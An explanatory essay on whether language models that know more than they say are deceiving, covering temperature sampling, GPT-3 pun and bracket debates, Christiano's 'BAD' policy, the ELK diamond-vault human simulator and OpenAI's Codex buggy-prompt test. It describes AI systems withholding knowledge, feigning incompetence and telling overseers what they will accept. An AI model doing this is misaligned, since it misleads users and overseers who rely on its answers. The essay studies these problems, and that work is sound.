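# When a language model knows more than it says: whether the gap is deception, and what sampling can show

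## How a language model answers, and how the question arose with GPT-3

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Given the opening of a sentence, a question or half a page of code, it produces what is likely to come next. Companies build chatbots such as ChatGPT on programs of this kind. To continue text well, a model has to learn a good deal about the world from its training text, but its answers do not reliably show what it has learned. The same model may get a question wrong in one wording and right in another, or give a wrong answer when a researcher could read the right one from the numbers inside it. Researchers use the term "latent knowledge" for information that a model holds but does not show in its answers, whatever the reason.

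People have argued since 2020 about whether this gap is a form of deception. Some hold that a model is dishonest whenever it has the truth and outputs something else, whatever the cause. Others hold that a model deceives only if it causes a false belief in order to achieve some end. The disagreement is partly about what "deception" means and partly about what happens in a model while it produces a wrong answer, so this section first explains how a model answers.

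### From a prompt to an answer

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or runs of punctuation. The text a user supplies is the prompt. Course slides from Bryn Mawr College (2025) describe writing an answer as two repeated steps. First, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next, given all the text so far. Then the program draws one token from those probabilities and adds it to the text. The same process can answer a question. Teaching material from Stanford University uses the example of giving a model the words "Who wrote The Origin of Species" and looking at which word is most probable next.

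The model computes a probability distribution over possible continuations, and the user reads one draw from it, called a sample. Asking again may produce a different sample with a different answer. Someone who asks a question once and concludes that the model doesn't know the answer is relying on a single sample.

Temperature is a setting that reshapes the probabilities before the draw. The model gives each token w a score z(w), and the chance of drawing w is

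P(w) = exp(z(w)/T) / Σ exp(z(v)/T)

where T is the temperature and the sum runs over all tokens v. A temperature below 1 moves probability towards the tokens that were likely anyway, and a temperature above 1 moves it towards the rare ones, as Wiegmann, Hagen and colleagues (2024), in *Text Generation*, explain. Suppose a model has two possible answers to a question, and at temperature 1 it gives the right one 40 percent and the wrong one 60 percent. At temperature 0.5 the right answer drops to about 31 percent. At temperature 2 it climbs to about 45. At temperature 0, which in practice means always taking the most probable token (programmers call this greedy decoding), the wrong answer comes out every time, and nobody reading the answers would guess that the right one was a fairly close second.

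Sampling from the full distribution has the opposite problem, because it occasionally produces something absurd. In an example from the University of Washington's *Large Language Models*, greedy decoding continues "The city of Paris is" by saying that it is the capital of France, while unrestricted sampling produces "accordion Tuesday gravel". Testers therefore have to report which setting produced a failure. In *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*, Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis reported 157 tests from August 2020, all but nine of which were run at both temperature 0 and temperature 0.7.

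The steps between the prompt and the probabilities matter most for latent knowledge, and *Failure by Interference* (Rai, Moran and colleagues, 2025) describes them. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers, which passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the list and adds the result back in. The computing is done by attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and neurons, which are small units that respond to particular patterns in the list. After the last layer, one more multiplication turns the list at the final token into a score for every token in the vocabulary. These lists, which are updated at each layer, are the model's internal states. They differ from its weights, which are the numbers set during training that stay the same for every prompt.

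A language model's internal states can carry information that never appears in its output. To read it, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that takes the states as input and predicts one piece of information, such as whether an answer is correct. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) reports an experiment of this kind on artificial school-maths problems, where the researchers knew at every step which quantities a solver could already compute and which it needed next. Many of the model's mistakes came from internal states that marked a quantity as ready to compute when it was not. A probe could detect some of these mistakes before the model had written the first line of its solution. This shows that the states contain the information, but not whether the model uses it.

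### Text predictors and assistants

GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in May 2020, was only a text predictor. Vassar College's *Large Language Models Part 1* (2025) describes such models as learning by guessing the next word. The training procedure compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually came next in a real text, then adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. OpenAI repeated this over an enormous quantity of text, much of it from the internet. The procedure rewards a continuation for matching what people tend to write in that context, whether or not it is true. Early users noticed that when a prompt was full of spelling mistakes, the continuation was too.

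Today's chatbots begin the same way, and then their developers train them further. Typically, people write example conversations in which an assistant answers well, and the model learns to continue conversations that way. Another round of training makes the kinds of answers that raters prefer more probable. The finished model still computes probabilities for the next token and samples from them, but it now writes as the assistant by default. A model trained only to predict text has no default speaker and continues the text as whoever is speaking in it.

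A wrong answer may be an excellent prediction if the text a model is continuing shows a slow pupil facing a hard question. But an assistant that gets a user's plain question wrong has failed at what its developer trained it to do. Assistant training can still encourage false answers, because raters can prefer a pleasing answer to a true one.

### Demski's question about puns

The question of honesty came up when GPT-3 was only weeks old. Abram Demski (2020) posted *How "honest" is GPT-3?* on the AI Alignment Forum on 8 July. He started from a conversation between the writer Gwern Branwen and the model. Branwen had asked for a funny story about cats with many puns on things like meowing or fur. GPT-3 produced a story about a cat named Bob who searches Google and gets peculiar results, but it contained no recognisable pun. When Branwen asked for its favourite cat pun, GPT-3 picked the line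 "You didn't eat all my fish, did you?" and explained that one could replace "fish" with "cats". Branwen pointed out that the two words sound nothing alike, and GPT-3's next favourite involved swapping "fetch" for "ketchup".

Demski was struck by how well the warped explanations fitted the warped puns. Perhaps the explanations had something to do with why GPT-3 had produced those puns, or perhaps it was only imitating a person explaining a pun, with no connection to whatever had generated the pun. He took the worry from Paul Christiano's essay "Inaccessible Information", which described AI systems that use what they know to find answers people will rate highly. He thought a lesser version of this might already be happening in GPT-3.

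Demski set out three possibilities, in order of how impressive each would be:

1. GPT-3 is bad at making puns and independently bad at explaining them, and the two abilities share no knowledge of puns. Its explanations are then cut off from its reasons. Demski called such a model "dishonest" by default, and not smart enough for the word "honest" to mean much.
2. GPT-3 is bad at both because it draws on the same poor understanding, or partly the same one, in both tasks. It then answers honestly to the best of that understanding, because this is the strategy that training happened to find.
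3. GPT-3 uses its understanding deceptively. It might know quite well what makes a pun funny and fail on purpose to explain it, imitating the way people commonly fail.

He guessed, without much confidence, that the two abilities shared nothing. The description of the deceptive case is slightly inconsistent. It starts from the premise that the model doesn't understand puns, but its example is a model that does. People went on to argue about the example.

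In this scheme, an explanation is "honest" if it comes from the same understanding that produced the pun, even if the explanation is completely wrong. Reading the explanation can't establish whether it came from that understanding.

Demski proposed training GPT-3 further on puns alone until it got better at making them, then asking it to explain some. If the explanations improved too, the two tasks probably shared a model of how puns work. He recognized that a system that used its understanding to mislead would also draw on it for both tasks, so the experiment could count against the first possibility but still not separate an honest model from a deceptive one. He also suggested giving GPT-3 puns that other people had written, which needed no access to the weights. If it explained those fluently after doing so badly with its own, the two abilities were probably separate. Branwen tried this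 the same day, and GPT-3 failed.

### John and the parentheses

Demski later added to his post that there was now a $1,000 bounty for a closely related question. It was offered by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been writing about the dangers of advanced AI for two decades. Yudkowsky had seen a transcript that Arthur Breitman made with AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game then running on a version of GPT-3. In it, a teacher tries to show a character named John how to recognise balanced parentheses, which are strings in which every opening bracket has a closing partner in the right order. John never learns to do it. By one reader's count, he answered 18 of 32 questions correctly, about as many as he would have by guessing at random.

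Yudkowsky wrote on Twitter that this could be the first case of an AI "pretending to be stupider than it is". GPT-3 might be unable to recognise balanced brackets, or might need a different prompt to do so. But since it predicts text, it might also have predicted that John wouldn't learn. Yudkowsky asked readers whether, given John's earlier lines, they would expect him to succeed in the next ones. He found it most frightening that nobody could tell which explanation was right.

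Only OpenAI could claim the bounty, and to do so it needed a way to tell definitively whether GPT-3 had "deliberately" held back in that particular run. Yudkowsky expected the money to go unclaimed. He ruled out the dull solution of showing that GPT-3 could not learn brackets of that difficulty under any prompting. He also urged OpenAI to record the inputs and the random seeds, the numbers that determine each draw, so that anyone could reproduce an interesting run exactly.

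The transcript was weak evidence of play-acting. Breitman had edited out a place where the teacher gave wrong feedback, so the errors were not all John's. John got a string wrong after the teacher had told him the answer for it, yet according to an earlier passage he had answered everything correctly. If GPT-3 was portraying a consistent slow learner, it was doing so badly. The game was also a poor setting for testing the model. Its makers had trained the model further on adventure stories and added text to the prompt, and players could not see the full prompt or the probabilities.

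Other people also tried the task. One commenter wrote a prompt that got four short strings right on first attempts: GPT-3 labelled ( ) and a six-bracket string as balanced, and ( and ) ( as unbalanced. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the strings were short and random guessing would get all four right one time in sixteen. Another tester, who had access to OpenAI's own interface, found that GPT-3 did very badly with parentheses on their own, though it could repair them inside code such as f(f(f(x))). He suspected that it had trouble with counting. Someone else spent a long time in AI Dungeon, casting characters as mathematicians and offering one of them $1,000 to learn. He reasoned that if John's failure was an act, a brilliant character should do better. The brilliant characters also did very badly, which is evidence against the play-acting explanation, though limited evidence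 because it comes from AI Dungeon.

A cleaner test came up in the same discussion. It involves putting the same question to a clever character and a dim one, then comparing the probability that GPT-3 gives to the correct answer. A large gap would show that the character affects that probability, but not whether the model had worked out the correct answer while producing the dim character's wrong one.

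A model can fail at brackets even when it isn't playing a character like John. In *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, Sato (2026) asked GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from December 2025, to judge all 2,046 possible strings of up to ten brackets. It got every one right, then erred on a string of eleven. Sato used greedy decoding and one fixed prompt, and the choice of prompt can matter a good deal. When Sato tested a smaller model, Qwen2.5-14B, on multiplication, it made no mistakes with numbers up to 26 under one wording of the request and up to 43 under another. A failure under one prompt is therefore weak evidence of what a model could do under a different one.

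### Four reasons why knowledge goes unsaid

GPT-3 may have had no latent knowledge of puns and brackets. If it did have some, at least four things could have kept that knowledge out of its answers.

The simplest case is recall failure, in which the model has a fact or can do something but does not produce it when asked, much as a person fails to come up with a familiar name. Rai and colleagues found something close to this when they gave seven small models, GPT-2 and others with up to seven billion weights, lines of code that needed one to four closing brackets. All seven models closed one or two correctly. Most did poorly with three or four, and GPT-2 XL got none of those right. Yet some attention heads inside the models promoted the correct token across several versions of the task, while many less reliable components promoted wrong tokens and outweighed them. When the researchers amplified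 the ten best heads in GPT-2 XL, its accuracy rose from 0 to about 100 percent. They chose those heads using examples whose answers they knew, so part of the improvement came from the selection, and they acknowledge that artificial data may have made the method look better than it is. Still, GPT-2 XL had working components for a task it failed every time, and the prompts did not give it a character to play.

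Imitation means producing what a certain kind of speaker would say, including that speaker's mistakes. Breitman favoured this reading of his transcript. He wrote that raw GPT-3 will probably give a good definition of a monotreme if asked for one, but that in a role-play it will predict that your stoner friend or your young nephew doesn't know. Replying to Demski, Donald Hobson added that if GPT-3 had learned that text by AI systems usually makes less sense than text by people, it might write nonsense in response to prompts that presented an AI as the speaker. Branwen answered that he saw no real difference in quality between prompts that mentioned an AI and prompts that didn't. Imitation also covers two different processes that give the same words. A model might compute the correct answer and then spoil it to suit John, or it might produce a John-like answer without computing the correct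 one.

Some knowledge cannot be put into words. The standard human example comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, who observed in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that we can know more than we can tell. We can pick out a familiar face in a crowd of thousands, but we usually cannot say how. Polanyi noted that the police could still draw on this knowledge by having witnesses assemble a face from a collection of noses, mouths and other features. In his view, the witnesses had known the face all along, though they could not put all they knew into words. A model that closes brackets correctly in code may similarly be unable to state the rule it follows. Its skill consists of arithmetic on long lists of numbers, and the text it learned from contains no description of that arithmetic. An examiner can detect the skill by watching the model write code, but will miss it if they accept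 only explanations.

Withholding is leaving out something one knows and could say. It isn't always sinister. A doctor may keep a suspicion to herself until the test results arrive, and an assistant may openly decline to explain how to build a weapon, which misleads no one. A card player, though, withholds in order to mislead. Yudkowsky's word "deliberately" points to this fourth reason, which requires more of a model than the others do. The model has to be able to state the information, and something in the model has to steer the answer away from that information.

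These reasons can mix. A model writing the lines of a bluffing card player is imitating someone who withholds, and people may reasonably disagree about whether the model itself withholds anything. Each reason also calls for a different kind of elicitation, which means any attempt to get a model to show what it knows or can do, whether by prompting, repeated sampling, time to reason or further training. Rewording the prompt may fix a recall failure. When the model is imitating someone, it helps to change the speaker, and with Polanyi's kind of knowledge, it helps to ask the model to do the task rather than explain it. Withholding is harder to plan for, because whatever steers the model away from the answer under one prompt may do so under the next.

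### Knowing, and knowing that one knows

People can know more than they say, whether or not they realize it. Someone with a name on the tip of her tongue is aware that she knows it, but someone who swears he never learned the name of his first schoolteacher may still pick it out of a list at once. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) open the chapter on large language models in *Speech and Language Processing* with a line from an Agatha Christie novel about how people know much more than they realize.

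In a model, too, the internal states can carry the right answer without anything in the model marking it as known in a way that can affect what the model does or reports about itself. These two facts need separate evidence. A probe can provide evidence that the states carry the answer, but it cannot show by itself that the model marks the answer as known, because the researcher builds the probe from outside and supplies the labels.

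Recall failure, imitation and the lack of words can all occur in a model that doesn't know what it knows. It is hard to see how such a model could withhold anything, since withholding a fact seems to require knowing that one has it. A defender of the word "withholding" might reply that training could give a model a habit of avoiding certain facts without any internal sign that it knows them, and that this would harm people who rely on its answers just as much. The two views already disagree about whether to call that withholding, or deception. On John's view, then, even proof that GPT-3's internal states contained the correct answers would not have shown that GPT-3 was pretending.

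## The view that leaving knowledge unsaid is dishonest whatever the cause

One view of honesty judges an answer by its effect on the reader. On this view, when a model has information that supports a good answer but gives a worse one, it misleads the person who asked to the same degree whether it was imitating a slow pupil, failed to retrieve the fact or followed some plan. A reader who trusted John's verdicts on brackets would have come away with the same false beliefs whatever went on inside GPT-3.

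Suppose two chatbots each tell a patient that two medicines are safe to combine, although both have information that the combination is unsafe. In the first, the components that carry the warning are outweighed by others that favour a soothing reply. The second gives a soothing reply because it has worked out that such replies keep customers. The patient takes the same tablets either way and cannot tell which kind of chatbot she used. Because the chatbot's intention makes no difference to her injury, a rule that protects her has to be based on the gap between the answer and the information behind it.

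A model doesn't break this rule by being wrong about the two medicines if it never learned anything about them, or by openly declining to answer. But the rule uses "deception" in a broad sense, in which systematically causing false beliefs is enough, even if nobody intends them. The narrow sense also requires that the false beliefs serve a purpose.

### Answers that people find plausible

Paul Christiano's "Inaccessible Information" (2020), the essay behind Demski's worry about GPT-3, gives a reason to expect such gaps. Suppose a company trains a model to predict what a woman, Alice, will say next. To predict well, the model may build a detailed picture of what she is thinking. People can check its predictions against her next words, but nobody can check a claim about her thoughts. Christiano called information accessible if people can check it directly, or if a model trained on checkable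 questions would also report it correctly. He called the rest inaccessible. Alice's thoughts are probably inaccessible, because a model that uses them to predict her words still lacks a mechanism for describing them.

Now the company trains the model to answer questions such as "Is Alice actually happy?" It needs a loss L(x, y), a penalty for giving answer y to question x, and the penalty can depend only on things that people are able to judge. They can ask whether the answer sounds credible, for instance, and whether it fits what the model said before. One policy the model might learn is to put its picture of Alice into words. Another is to output

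y* = argmin L(x, y),

the answer with the smallest penalty. This second policy, which Christiano named BAD, swaps the question about Alice for a question about which answer will go down best with the trainers.

BAD gives the honest answer unless a credible falsehood would score better, so a model that understands the scoring well scores at least as high by following BAD as by answering honestly. BAD may also be easier to learn, since it doesn't need a mechanism for describing thoughts. Christiano added that the truth sometimes looks slightly wrong to people, in which case training favours BAD over honesty.

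This argument is based on incentives, and no experiment supports it. Demski thought that finding out whether GPT-3 already did something like this would probably require access to its weights.

### The diamond in the vault

A year later, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) gave the problem a more exact setting in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. They imagine a security system that guards a diamond with many sensors and moving parts. At its centre is a predictor that uses the camera footage so far and a proposed series of actions to predict what the camera will show next. The system searches through possible actions and carries out those whose predicted footage looks good to people.

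Some of these plans are far too complicated for a person to follow, and one of them might replace the diamond with a fake or interfere with the camera while the footage still looks perfect. To predict that footage correctly, the predictor has to take the interference into account, so it contains the information the owners need.

The natural remedy is to add a reporter, a component that reads the predictor's internal states and answers questions in plain language. People would train it on scenarios simple enough for them to be sure what happened, and hope that it stays honest in harder ones. Christiano and his co-authors describe two reporters that this training could produce. The direct translator converts what the predictor has computed into human terms. If the predictor tracks what occupies each point in space, the translator locates the diamond and reports "in the vault" or "in a robber's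 pack". The human simulator predicts what a person would conclude from the footage and the actions alone, and gives that as its answer.

The Alignment Research Center, which published the original report, compares their answers to the question "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" in its *ELK prize results*.

| What the camera shows | What happens | Human simulator | Direct translator |
|---|---|---|---|
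| Diamond in place | Diamond in place | Yes | Yes |
| Diamond in place | Diamond gone | Yes | No |

Training cannot separate the translator from the simulator. Let T(s) be the answer that the predictor's states support in scenario s, and H(s) the answer that a person would reach from the footage and the actions. The translator outputs T(s) and the simulator outputs H(s). People supply the labels, so training penalizes a reporter whenever its answer differs from H(s). But the trainers have chosen scenarios that people understand, where T(s) = H(s), so both reporters finish with zero loss. They differ only in scenarios where T(s) ≠ H(s), which nobody could label correctly.

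Human error makes matters worse. If the labellers misread ten videos out of 10,000, the translator is marked wrong on those ten. The simulator reproduces the labellers' mistakes, so it is marked wrong on none, and training favours it.

Better data helps only up to a point. A trusted person could operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label the footage knowing what really happened. Those labels would catch a reporter that simulates a naive observer, but not one that reasons from the footage as well as any person could, because that reporter would see through every trick a person could devise. The second reporter would still miss a trick that relied on physics no human understands.

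Preferring the simpler reporter does not obviously help either. Christiano and his co-authors give an example in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. People in this world see only how many cells are on in each region, and they reason about familiar moving objects. The translator has to store the exact pattern of cells that makes up each object, so its length grows in proportion to the object's size. The rules that people use to reason about the objects grow more slowly, so once the objects are big enough, the human simulator may be the simpler program. Rewarding varied answers, on the grounds that the translator's answers vary with what really happens, also fails, because a reporter can earn that reward by answering partly at random.

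These are worst-case arguments. In this line of research, a training method fails once someone finds one plausible situation, however unlikely, in which it produces the wrong reporter. Christiano and colleagues thought it quite plausible that a reporter trained on easy questions would be honest on hard ones, and Christiano gave perhaps a 50 percent chance that a worst-case solution exists. The group showed that a perfect record on questions people can check doesn't guarantee honest answers to questions they can't, though they did not find a human simulator inside a working chatbot. The missing guarantee matters because users normally ask a chatbot questions they can't answer themselves.

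### Whether the vault's designers called this deception

The human simulator predicts a person's answer without aiming to fool anyone, and the owners lose the diamond. It looks like an example for the broad view, but Christiano and his co-authors did not rest their case on the word "deception". They stressed that their questions concern the outside world, not what the AI system is "trying" to do or whether it is "lying", and they listed defining "honesty" among the problems they set aside. They also treated deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well in training and seeks power after release, as a separate problem that the same techniques might help with.

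*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* calls the translator "honest" throughout and aims to avoid a world in which powerful AI systems search for plans to fool people and hold back critical information. But its formal goal doesn't mention motive. A solution succeeds if the model never answers a question with something it unambiguously "knows" to be worse than another answer. Two other Alignment Research Center publications also describe the problem in ways that require no claim about what the system wants. *ARC's first technical report*, which announced the work, identifies the core difficulty as translating between an AI's model of the world and a human's. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a follow-up, describes the task as distinguishing a prediction that the diamond will stay from a prediction that someone will tamper with the cameras.

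This research therefore supports only part of the broad view. It gives reason to treat the gap between a model's knowledge and its answer as dangerous, whatever the model's intention, but not to call every such gap deception.

*Strengthening the EU AI Act* (Franklin, Tomei and Gorman, 2023) comes close to this view. It gives a system that has information and does not disclose it when prompted as an example of deceptive behaviour, and it lists latent knowledge as one of several sources of deception. A few lines later it defines deception as an intentional act, which seems to contradict the example. But its definition of intention is broad, covering any system that people can understand as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective, whatever is happening inside the system. A reporter that followed BAD would probably meet that definition, but a recall failure would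 not.

### The Codex test

The vault is imaginary, but OpenAI ran an experiment on a real model in the same year. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) introduced Codex, a language model that writes computer programs, and included a test for what its researchers called misalignment. Suppose that a user wants output A and the model produces B. The model is misaligned if it meets two conditions:

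1. It is capable of producing A.
2. It is capable of distinguishing situations in which the user wants A from situations in which the user wants B.

The first condition excuses plain inability, and the second excuses a model that cannot tell what the user wants. Neither refers to the model's goals, so a model that only predicts text can fail the test as easily as one that schemes.

The researchers worried that a programmer who made a small mistake might get more mistakes back from Codex, because it had learned to predict code, and in real code one bug is often a sign of others. To test this, they gave Codex prompts containing subtle bugs, such as off-by-one errors and single-character typos, in code that would usually run but give the wrong result. They also told it to write correct code. For comparison, they gave it prompts containing high-quality code.

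Codex wrote buggy code more often after the buggy prompts, despite the instruction. The gap between the two conditions widened as the models got larger, presumably because larger models were better at predicting that bad code tends to follow bad code.

It is unclear how firmly the result meets the two conditions. For the first, the researchers reasoned that Codex could write better code, since it did so after good prompts. For the second, they assumed, but did not demonstrate in the experiment, that a little further training would easily teach Codex to detect an instruction to write correct code.

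They also discussed what they regarded as the most important rival explanation, that the buggy prompts might have been so unlike the training data that Codex could not write good code after them, even if it could after other prompts. They thought this unlikely to matter much, since the GitHub code Codex had learned from contains plenty of poor work and they had chosen bugs of a common kind. That argument is reasonable, but it makes the verdict depend on what counts as having an ability. If a model can do something under one prompt and not under another, a critic may say either that the second prompt hides the ability or that it removes it.

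Later work found related weaknesses but didn't repeat the test in this form. *Capturing Failures of Large Language Models via Human Cognitive Biases* (2022) used ideas from psychology to predict where Codex would go wrong. Codex's errors depended in predictable ways on how the prompt framed the task, its output shifted towards material placed in the prompt as an anchor, and it tended to produce code resembling common training examples. Using the same approach, the researchers got Codex to delete files it should have left alone. These results make it more plausible that context pulls a code model away from what its user wants, but they don't establish that the model had a correct program available each time. *Artificial or Just Artful?* (December 2025) described how a continuing tension between what pretraining rewards and the limits that later training imposes can lead code models to exploit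 signals in the prompt against the intended behaviour.

Codex is a useful example for the broad view because it is so ordinary. A user pastes in a loop that stops one step early, asks for correct code, and gets another loop with the same fault. If Codex could have written a correct one, she has a worse program than she needed, and she may well believe it works. OpenAI's researchers called this misalignment, but calling it deception requires a further argument about what deception is.

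### Deception as an effect

Biologists made an argument like this long before language models existed. Richard Dawkins and John Krebs, who studied animal signals in the 1970s and 1980s, helped found a tradition that explains deception by what a signal does. On this functional account, a signal deceives if the receiver wrongly takes it to indicate some condition and therefore acts in a way that benefits the sender. For example, a hoverfly's wasp-like stripes deceive birds, which treat them as a sign of a sting and leave the fly alone, even though the fly has no beliefs about birds.

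Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *AI Deception*, a large survey led from Peking University, adapt this idea to AI systems. At time t the sender emits a signal Y, the receiver forms a belief X about the situation and then takes an action A. The signal is deceptive if three conditions hold:

1. The action A brings the sender an actual or potential gain, which may be indirect or long-term.
2. Given the belief X, the action A is a reasonable response.
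3. The belief X conflicts with what the sender believes.

The survey calls it sustained deception when the receiver's beliefs keep drifting from reality over many steps and the drift adds to the sender's gain.

The human simulator clearly meets these conditions. It answers that the diamond is safe, although the predictor's states represent an empty pedestal. The owners believe the answer and approve the plan, which is what training rewarded. Codex fits less well. It learned by predicting code, and a programmer's acceptance of a buggy loop did not raise its score. Codex could meet the first condition if "indirect" gain included the subscriptions that keep a product running, but then nearly every answer from a commercial chatbot would bring a gain, and the condition would hardly exclude anything.

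The functional account replaces intention with benefit. It is narrower than the view that any unsaid knowledge is dishonest, because a model that fails to retrieve a fact does not benefit from the user's mistake. An outside observer can't check the third condition by comparing answers with the facts, because the condition compares the receiver's belief with the sender's. The survey notes that a deceived receiver may even believe something true. Applying the definition to a language model therefore requires some way to establish what the model believes.

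*Truthful AI* (2021), by Owain Evans and colleagues, proposes a standard for AI speech that requires neither benefit nor intention. It asks AI systems to avoid "negligent falsehoods", statements that carry an unacceptable risk of being false when the system could feasibly have recognised this. The comparison with negligence suits the broad view. A surgeon who leaves a swab inside a patient meant no harm, but the law holds her responsible because she could have counted the swabs. Similarly, an auditor who found that a chatbot could easily have caught its own error would not need to work out its motives. However, the proposal does not call all such falsehoods lies, since negligence is a separate and lesser charge.

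Christiano and colleagues saw the vault example as an obstacle to this programme. If people decide which answers count as truthful, a human simulator will satisfy them in every case they can judge. A standard for AI speech needs a way to detect violations, and user ratings alone cannot provide one.

### Whether every mistake becomes deceptive

Critics of the broad view can point to GPT-2 XL, which kept failing to close brackets although it had working components for the task. It would be very odd to call this deception. Similarly, a student who forgets a date in an exam and remembers it on the bus home gave a worse answer than her knowledge supported, but she was not dishonest. If the view counts all such failures as deception, the word no longer distinguishes a forgetful system from one that tailors its answers to its audience, and a large model will make forgetful errors constantly.

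A defender can begin with a stricter test of whether the model knows better. Christiano and his co-authors require that the model understand the question, that its answer be unambiguously wrong, and that it know the answer is wrong. They consider the third condition most likely to hold when a model correctly predicts the consequences of an event while denying that the event took place. They also look for a feature of the model's computation that tracks the fact and improves the model's performance because it does. A trace of the right answer that the model never uses would not qualify. These criteria exclude many accidental cases, but perhaps not that of GPT-2 XL, whose working components affected its output even though the others outweighed them.

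A better reply looks at the pattern of the errors. Chen and colleagues illustrate it with a model that cites articles which do not exist. If the model invents a reference because it has no access to real ones, that is an error. If the invention happens to impress a user, the error was useful by luck. It becomes deception once the model produces false references consistently and they reliably win trust or influence decisions. The survey proposes three signs of this:

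- The false signal becomes more likely as the gain from it rises.
- It recurs in similar contexts and strengthens over time.
- It changes what people believe and do, in a way that controlled experiments can measure.

Recurrence is weak evidence by itself. At temperature 0, a model that only slightly favours a wrong answer will still give it every time, and users may well act on it, whether or not anything is gained by the error. The first sign is much more informative. Researchers could ask a model the same questions with and without a hint of what the user hopes to hear, or compare its errors on answers that people can easily check with its errors on answers that they can't. A forgetful model should make about the same mistakes in both conditions, if the questions are equally hard. A human simulator should make mistakes where people would make them too.

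This reply saves the broad view from absurd results, but the view can no longer hold that leaving knowledge unsaid is dishonest whatever the cause. GPT-2 XL and the student no longer count as dishonest. Codex probably doesn't either, since its bugs followed the bugs in the prompt and not any reward for fooling the programmer. The view still covers errors that track what people will accept. Such errors don't establish that a model has a purpose, although someone who thinks deception needs one may count tracking acceptance as a purpose. Training can favour answers that happen to please people, much as birds favoured striped flies, without giving the model a representation of anyone's false belief or an aim of producing one. The human simulator is such a model, and it is the best example for the broad view.

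For ordinary recall failures, a defender of this view would do better to argue negligence than dishonesty. The user still has a complaint if the system could feasibly have caught its error, and the developer can still have a duty to fix it. But then the claim that unsaid knowledge is dishonest *whatever* the cause is too strong, because we need some evidence about the cause to tell whether the user's complaint is one of dishonesty or negligence.

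## The view that deception needs a purpose

People who hold that deception needs a purpose use the word only for systems that mislead people for some end. The distinction affects how a system is repaired, even when the bad advice is the same, as it was with the two chatbots that advised a patient about her medicines. If the cause is a retrieval fault, the problem stays fixed once engineers fix it. If the system soothes customers for gain, it may start doing so in a new way when the company blocks the old one.

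### A cartoon and a photograph

Several people who replied to Yudkowsky's bounty in 2020 thought "deliberately" was the wrong word for what GPT-3 had done. One commenter compared it to a system asked for a cartoon. Even if the system can also produce a photorealistic picture, nobody is surprised to get a cartoon or accuses the system of hiding its skill at photographs. The commenter advised measuring a system against the task people set it. In Breitman's game, GPT-3's task was to continue a story about John, a pupil who kept making mistakes, and it is reasonable to continue that story with John making more of them.

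On this account, the model is only writing the lines of a character, the pupil, and readers wrongly assume that it is trying to learn because the dialogue looks like a lesson.

Another early test of GPT-3 led to the same misunderstanding. The tester asked how many eyes various things have, and GPT-3 answered two for a giraffe, eight for a spider, and one each for the sun and a blade of grass. The tester concluded that it couldn't object to a nonsensical question. Nick Cammarata then showed that GPT-3 would object if the prompt contained examples of someone calling out nonsense. GPT-3 already had this ability when it answered the question about grass, though the answer gave no hint of it. It would be strange to say that GPT-3 had been concealing the ability, since it was continuing a quiz in which every question got a direct answer.

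Another reply to the bounty said that, for a text predictor, pretending to be stupid would mean predicting a less likely sequence in order to serve some other goal. Training pushes the model to give wrong answers about as often as they occur in writing of this kind. If John's record makes a wrong answer 60 percent likely and the model gives one 60 percent of the time, it is predicting well. It would be pretending if it gave one 90 percent of the time because looking stupid brought it some further benefit.

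This criterion is clear but hard to use. Nobody knows the true q for a story that no one has written, so the departure from it can't be measured. The criterion also fits GPT-3 far better than a present-day chatbot. Developers routinely train chatbots to depart from q, since the most likely continuation of a rude message is often a rude reply. For an assistant, the natural baseline is what the user asked for. The cartoon comparison then counts against the model, because someone who asks for a photograph and gets a cartoon has good reason to ask why.

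Others in the discussion thought the bounty raised a real question about mechanism. A system that sees a photograph of a face and produces a picture of the same face from the side may have built a three-dimensional representation of the head, or it may have reached the picture in some other way. The same doubt applies to a model that writes a slow character. One participant pointed to a scene in which a character called Holo has to add 8, 2, 8, 1 and 1. She suggests 19, looks at the screen, and reads out the correct answer, 20. GPT-3 may already have had the correct answer available when it wrote 19, or it may have reached it only while writing the later line.

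For someone who thinks deception needs a purpose, proof that GPT-3 had 20 available would not establish that it was deceiving anyone. A crime novelist knows who the murderer is while she writes a detective's wrong guess, but she doesn't deceive anyone by publishing the book.

Pretending also takes a skill that mere imitation does not. *Pretending Not to Know Reveals a Capacity for Model-Based Self-Simulation* (Mazor, Firestone and Phillips, 2026) reports two game-based experiments with people. To pretend not to know something, a person has to work out how she would behave without that knowledge, and then behave that way. The researchers treat success at this as evidence of implicit self-knowledge, which people may have even if they cannot report it. GPT-3 had an easier way to produce the same behaviour, because its training text contained a great many confused pupils and it could imitate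 one without simulating its own ignorance.

### Role play

Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds turned the point about John into a general account of chatbots in *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023). They recommend describing a chatbot as playing a part, so that people can use ordinary words such as "knows" and "wants" for the character without attributing human mental states to the model underneath. The helpful assistant is also a part, which the developer's training and the opening prompt specify.

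They illustrate the account with the game of twenty questions. A chatbot agrees to think of an object, and the user asks whether it is alive, whether it fits in a box, and so on. A human player has an object in mind and withholds its name. The chatbot appears to do the same, but it may not have settled on any object. If the user gives up and asks for the answer, then regenerates that reply, the chatbot may name a different object that is equally consistent with its earlier answers.

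Shanahan and his co-authors distinguish three situations in which a chatbot makes a false statement. It may be making something up. It may be repeating an error or an outdated fact encoded in its weights, much as a person repeats a falsehood in good faith. Or it may be playing a deceptive character, for example because its prompt describes a dishonest salesman. Only the third case involves an aim that a false belief would serve, and on this account the aim belongs to the character the chatbot is playing.

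Some writers go further and imagine a predictor far more capable than any character it writes. If people of ordinary ability wrote most of its training text, the predictor would keep writing at that level. It might even detect a character's mistake and leave it in, because the mistake was the likely continuation. Such a system could have an enormous amount of latent knowledge and leave it out of its text without any purpose in doing so.

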